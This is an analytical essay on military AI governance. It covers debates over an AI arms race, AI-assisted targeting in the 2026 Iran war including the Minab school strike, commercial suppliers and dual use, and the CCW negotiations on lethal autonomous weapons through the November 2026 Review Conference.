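In 2024, Scharre argued against the term "arms race" because the US military spent so little on AI, about 1 percent of its budget by the best independent estimates he cited. He said AI was "not even a priority". Officials talked about AI a lot, but inertia mostly drove the budget. He accepted that there was intense competition in the technology between countries and between companies.

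His figure predates January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. Budget share is also a poor measure of software, which can change what a force does for far less than the price of a ship. The United States bought three destroyers of one class for $10 billion, by Scharre's account. Companies pay for much of the underlying research, so the competition could be fierce without showing up in defence spending.

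Payne knew of Scharre's related objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He accepted the description but thought there was an arms race anyway, because America and China each invest for fear of being left behind. His test was why armed forces spend money on AI, rather than how much they spend, which was Scharre's concern. By that test, even a small budget could be part of a race if each side raised it in response to the other.

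Kaspersen told Scharre that she liked his alternative to "arms race", a race to lead in AI and write the rules of the next century, because "those who write the rules also lead in this field". Her preference is compatible with her belief that AI is escalatory, because a crisis can get out of hand without any build-up of weapons. It is harder to reconcile with her 2016 article, which had "arms race" in the title. Scharre's wording moves the contest from weapons to standards and influence, a theme that was much less prominent in 2016.

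### Speed and the Iran war

Kaspersen says very little about the speed of machines in combat. In the 2024 conversation she mentions speed only when discussing how fast people transmit data, take it up and use it in their decisions. In 2016 the phrase "snap decisions" comes from other people's case for autonomous weapons, and her own complaint is that technology changes faster than law. She does not argue in either place that machines might fight too fast for leaders to stop a war, though that argument is common in this field.

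The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a test of the kind of speed she mentioned. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Officers use Maven, a command and intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir, as a decision-support system.

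A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, and there were more than a thousand. But this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. A hundred teams working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war. The total reached 13,000 within a month, or between 400 and 500 a day, so the opening day had more than twice the average number of strikes.

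Some testimony suggests that the time was too short. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, although he gave no figure. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that AI leaves less time to intervene and that human approval may not be enough. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) is more favourable about the speed but still calls for analysts who know when to question a recommendation.

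The speed of the strikes did not win the war. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thought that leaders had mistaken the pace and scale of strikes for victory. If he is right, states have less to gain from racing each other than they think, but they might still race because the security dilemma depends on what they believe.

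The war is a weak test of the RAND scenario. President Trump ordered the attack, and his forces used Maven to help carry it out. Nothing in these accounts suggests that leaders went to war because they feared an Iranian machine would act first.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

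Most of what is known about the causes comes from press reports about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was an outdated military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. US officials also cited ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

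The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates what the article reports. The review it describes reportedly found three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) adds stale satellite imagery.

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He was probably right, but a person who approves a target from an old record may have no reason to doubt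 it.

Armed forces made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI only copies what people already do, it can produce the same errors faster.

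This is probably the best explanation of how speed contributed at Minab. A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look for newer information. But a force that strikes a thousand targets in a day has a thousand records to check, and this force had reportedly cut the staff who might have checked them.

Maven's supporters say that it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that its early use in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the US military introduced it, though this doesn't show that the software was responsible, because other things about the campaign may have changed too. Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according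 to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### How dual use reversed

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Kaspersen told Scharre that the term used to refer to publicly funded military innovation whose backers had to demonstrate a civilian use. Now, she said, companies develop the technology for civilians "without that same burden of proof" that it is safe for military use. Armed forces are "at the receiving end" and may buy it with less scrutiny than before.

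The two burdens are different. Showing that a military project had a civilian use helped to justify its cost, but it did not show that the product was safe. Armies relied on their own testing for any assurance of safety, and they can still test what they buy. Kaspersen's 2016 article gives a better reason to worry, which is that companies were drawing talented people away from the armed forces and so reducing the forces' ability to test and verify the technology.

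According to Scharre, the US Defense Department alone paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960, but only 3 percent in 2024. The department could once steer technology by deciding that something, such as rockets, was important. Now it has to bring in technology from companies, and its purchasing rules were not designed for that. Scharre added that the US military fears falling behind China, whose companies have access to much of the same commercial technology. Slow procurement could therefore feed the security dilemma, which helps explain Kaspersen's remark that procurement had become "a strategic issue".

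Countries that import modern weapons still depend on the supplier after the purchase. Payne compared such weapons to a leased car whose driver never opens the bonnet. The importing country may not understand how the weapons work, and they stay competitive only until the next upgrade, which the supplier controls. He noted that Britain's signals intelligence agency had just arranged for Amazon to store its data, so even a rich country with its own technology industry was in this position to some extent.

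Kaspersen extended the point to infrastructure, telling Scharre that most digital traffic travels through undersea cables and that most of those cables are privately owned, increasingly by the same handful of companies that lead in AI. She said most commercial satellites are privately owned too. Scharre gave the example of Starlink, a satellite network run by a private company that had a good deal of influence over how Ukraine could use it in the war.

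An army can escape this dependence by building weapons that need no connection. A drone that makes its own decisions needs no satellite link, but then nobody can call it back. Scharre had seen in Ukraine how jamming encouraged developers to add autonomy, and an unreliable supplier could have the same effect.

### Armed groups and suppliers

In 2016 Kaspersen's main conclusion from the private sector's lead was that terrorists and criminals would get the weapons. In 2024 she talked about procurement, cables, satellites and the role of private companies in war. Scharre, not Kaspersen, brought up terrorists, who he thought might exploit open-source AI.

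Her emphasis clearly changed, but the later concern already appeared in the 2016 article, which quotes the roboticist Mary Cummings, a former fighter pilot, asking what happens when governments look to corporations for the latest defence technology. Kaspersen did not pursue the question there and turned to terrorists. She raised the subject of new suppliers with Payne in 2021, and in 2023 she asked Miller about technological elites with "enormous amounts of power" but no formal accountability. Her guests' interests may explain some of the difference, since Scharre had written at length about military purchasing. There is no sign that she stopped worrying about armed groups.

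Miller doubted that companies could dominate states for long, because states have armies, courts and the power to tax. He also could not imagine a country making serious use of advanced AI models in defence if the companies that made them were based entirely abroad. That leaves countries without such companies in a weak position, and he said they were privately "freaking out".

Even the United States, which has most of the leading companies, has become entangled with its suppliers. In June 2026 the Trump administration sided with Elon Musk in a federal lawsuit over a data centre. It defended the site on national security grounds, saying it had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

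## The CCW and other ways to govern military AI

When Kaspersen wrote about the CCW in June 2016, its members had just met for the third year in a row to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons. She doubted they would agree on one. People confused the terms, few governments wanted a ban, and the technology was spreading beyond a handful of large armies, which makes non-proliferation harder. She wanted to bring companies into a wider forum and to rely on soft governance first. Ten years later, the CCW's members have a working definition and much broader support for new rules, but they still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

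### The remedy of 2016

Kaspersen said governments were reluctant partly because of cost, as well as the worry about groups like ISIS. Personnel costs make up much of a typical defence budget, and swarms of small robots might do some of the same work for far less.

Her proposed platform would monitor new technologies and make recommendations about their effects on international security. Companies would take part alongside governments and be open about what their inventions could do, even if they had no military use in mind. The platform would also collect knowledge, map existing efforts, and look beyond "killer robots" to problems such as unemployment and inequality, which can also destabilise countries. She did not say who would run it, or why a company would reveal a capability if that might lead to restrictions on its product.

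Kaspersen adopted Marchant and Wallach's case for soft governance, which is that law is slow, national and divided into separate fields, while technology changes fast, crosses borders and is often most dangerous where fields meet. A laboratory standard can set out how engineers should test a system, a certifier can check that they did, and an insurer can charge more if they did not. She accepted that such measures are hard to enforce, so states would still need binding laws and regulators "to forestall serious harms". She did not specify those harms, but weapons that choose whom to kill seem an obvious candidate, so the article is compatible with a treaty on them.

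Soft governance suits companies better than armies, which test weapons in secret and rarely need an insurer's approval. Procurement is more promising, because a defence ministry can write a standard into a contract. UNODA lists a briefing on procurement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute at the CCW talks in March 2026. In its description of the event, the institute calls procurement the phase in which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. But the buyer has to want the safeguards, and a certificate would probably not have stopped the Russian operators who sent drones to a petrol station.

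### Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and chips

Kaspersen suggested that AI governance could learn from the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s. Chemical companies make substances that have lawful uses but can also go into weapons, so the convention's designers had to reconcile commercial interests with testing, verification and declarations of what companies have. She thought AI developers might similarly declare relevant breakthroughs.

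The comparison helps show how to involve industry but is less useful on verification. Inspectors can check a chemical stockpile against the declared amount, but copying a targeting program leaves the original intact, so they would find nothing missing. Kaspersen acknowledged in the same article that restrictions are much harder to enforce when the "weapon" is software. The convention is also a binding treaty with its own inspectors, so it supports her point about hard law rather than the case for soft governance.

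In the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, Kaspersen told Scharre that both of them had been concerned about the limits of the nuclear analogy, though she didn't say what those limits were. She still thought there was much to learn from how states had governed nuclear energy. Scharre mostly defended the analogy. He said treaties, inspections and safeguards had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while more countries gained civilian nuclear power, and that this worked partly because states controlled plutonium and uranium. He thought controlling advanced chips could play the same role for AI, since one company in Taiwan makes them with technology from only three countries.

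Scharre saw it as an advantage that chip controls would leave 99 percent of AI applications alone. For autonomous weapons this is a serious gap, because controls on the most powerful chips would not have affected the cheap minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones.

Kaspersen also asked Scharre about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He said the United States gave this technology to its rivals so that a rogue Soviet commander could not use a bomb. He thought governments might also find safety measures worth sharing for military AI, such as a reliable way to call off an attack.

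Kaspersen concluded in the Carnegie Council conversation that AI is too varied for any single system of governance, and Scharre agreed. His priority was independent testing of the most capable models, and he was less worried about autonomous weapons. He cited commercial aviation as an example of high safety standards that spread around the world. Separate arrangements make sense because the problems differ. For example, testing a laboratory's newest model reveals little about whether a commander should send a cheap drone into a city.

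The danger is that none of the arrangements will cover military uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. Kaspersen described the work on international AI governance frameworks, apart from the work on a weapons treaty, as "more in the civilian domain". Given that distinction, the Carnegie Council's 2023 framework, which she worked on, is weak evidence of what she wanted for weapons, because it is a proposal for AI governance in general.

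### Too slow, and too few scientists

By 2024 Kaspersen's main complaint about treaties was that they take too long. She told Scharre that agreements on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests took "eight, nine, up to 15 or 16 years to put together", and added, "We do not have that time when it comes to AI".

Her range fits the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a Geneva working group and its successors negotiated from 1980 to 1992. It is too long for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, less than three years after Britain tabled a draft. Formal negotiations on the nuclear test ban also took under three years, but they followed decades of failed attempts, and the treaty has never entered into force. How long a treaty takes depends a lot on when one starts counting, and even more on whether the main powers want an agreement.

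The autonomous weapons talks fit her warning. CCW experts first met on the subject in 2014, and the current plan runs to 2028. Part of the problem is that the expert group has met formally for only ten days a year. According to Reaching Critical Will, the members' shortened annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

Kaspersen also told Scharre that a scientific dialogue between governments "went missing" as development moved from the defence industry to commercial companies. She said scientists then had to find a role in talks among diplomats whose technical understanding was declining, which she found "quite worrying". She had similarly written in 2016 that officials rarely understood what start-ups were building and that engineers struggled to see its dark side. She offered no evidence of a decline on either occasion, such as the number of scientists in national delegations.

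Unofficial talks between experts from rival states, known as track-two dialogue, could fill some of the gap. Kaspersen called these talks essential for de-escalation and was glad that scientists were returning to them. Scharre had discussed military AI with people from competitor nations and found the discussions candid and constructive. He would not describe them because they have to stay private to work, which makes their value hard for others to judge.

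Kaspersen did not address Scharre's complaint about the consensus rule, and her 2016 article does not mention the rule. The speeches she delivered on Nakamitsu's behalf do not show her own view of it.

### The text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted its final report. The group's 2023 mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), was to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the report leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states agreed.

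The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting a few days later and called it "a monumental result", according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The result contains a definition of LAWS, a requirement for human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

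The definition partly clears up the confusion that Kaspersen complained about. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers built it for. It covers a weapon that receives a class of targets and decides which ones to attack, but may not cover one that attacks a particular formation soldiers have identified. By this test, the Zaporizhzhia drone and Kaspersen's 2016 example of a system that destroys armoured vehicles in a set area would probably both count as LAWS.

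States agreed on this wording but not on what it commits them to. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis in EJIL: Talk!, fairly describes this outcome in its subtitle, *Consensus Without Agreement?*

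Supporters of a treaty were disappointed too. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the draft's definition or reduce its scope. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

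Kaspersen's point about weak government support now needs qualifying. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later there were more than 70, including 66 CCW members by Stop Killer Robots' count (2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in October 2026. But supporting negotiations is different from supporting the full ban Kaspersen wrote about, since the draft prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons and regulates others.

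### The Review Conference

Before the Review Conference in November, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. A clear majority supported a binding protocol on that timetable early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

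| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
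| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the conference settled on the last version, and the talks will continue until 2028. Løvold openly criticizes the outcome, and parts of his account rely on what delegates told him about closed meetings. He blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but in his description of the final night, only Russia objects to specific words.

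Russia had told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best place to discuss these weapons and that taking the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. It also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It therefore wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it can veto any rule.

These events strongly support Kaspersen's warning about time. They give less support to her explanation that too little technical understanding was holding the talks back. The experts produced a workable definition over three years of detailed exchanges, but the conference then failed over the word "negotiate". Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. More scientists at the talks would not have changed that, so Scharre's complaint about consensus explains the result better.

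Her concern about companies is somewhat better supported. In den Bosch thanked states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society and academia for their part in the work, but did not mention the firms that build the technology. Some may have attended in another capacity, but they were evidently not the full partners she had wanted in 2016.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Payne raised a more basic problem when Kaspersen interviewed him in 2021. Uploading new software can make a human-controlled drone autonomous, so inspecting the drone reveals little about what it will do later. He doubted that states could define a limit on autonomy or verify that others were respecting it.

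The September definition solves part of this problem. If it depends on what a system can do, an army cannot avoid it just by keeping a person at the controls during an inspection. But it is unclear whether "capable" includes what the system could do after an upload. Excluding that would leave Payne's problem unsolved, while including it may extend the definition to almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor.

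A better reply is that states can restrict how armies use a weapon and investigate after an attack. Most of the law of war works this way, since nobody can inspect a rifle to find out whether a soldier will shoot prisoners with it. This approach worked after the Zaporizhzhia strike, but if the drone had carried an antenna and an encrypted computer, investigators might never have learned whether a person or the software chose the target.

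### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states that want rules on these weapons will have to make them outside the CCW. There are precedents. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left the CCW after a disappointing review conference in 1996 and had a treaty ready to sign by the end of 1997, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days.

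This is a good objection to Kaspersen's view that treaties are too slow. A group of willing states can move quickly, and campaigners argue that the resulting treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among governments that never sign. The same route might suit a narrower ban. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, proposes one on autonomous weapons that target people. That ban might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, though, which was searching for propane tanks.

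The best reply on Kaspersen's side is that landmines were an old weapon of declining value to many armies, while autonomous drones are becoming more useful every year. Even the landmine treaty has weakened under pressure. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face that pressure from the start, and the countries doing most to develop them would not be members. It could still bind the states that joined, and Kaspersen's 2016 argument for hard law does not rule out such a treaty.

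Scharre was encouraged in 2024 by the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva. In November 2026, according to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the meeting included this. The understanding avoids the long drafting process that Kaspersen complained about, but no text defines what counts as involvement. Even an officer who approves a target from an outdated record, as someone may have done at Minab, is involved in the decision.
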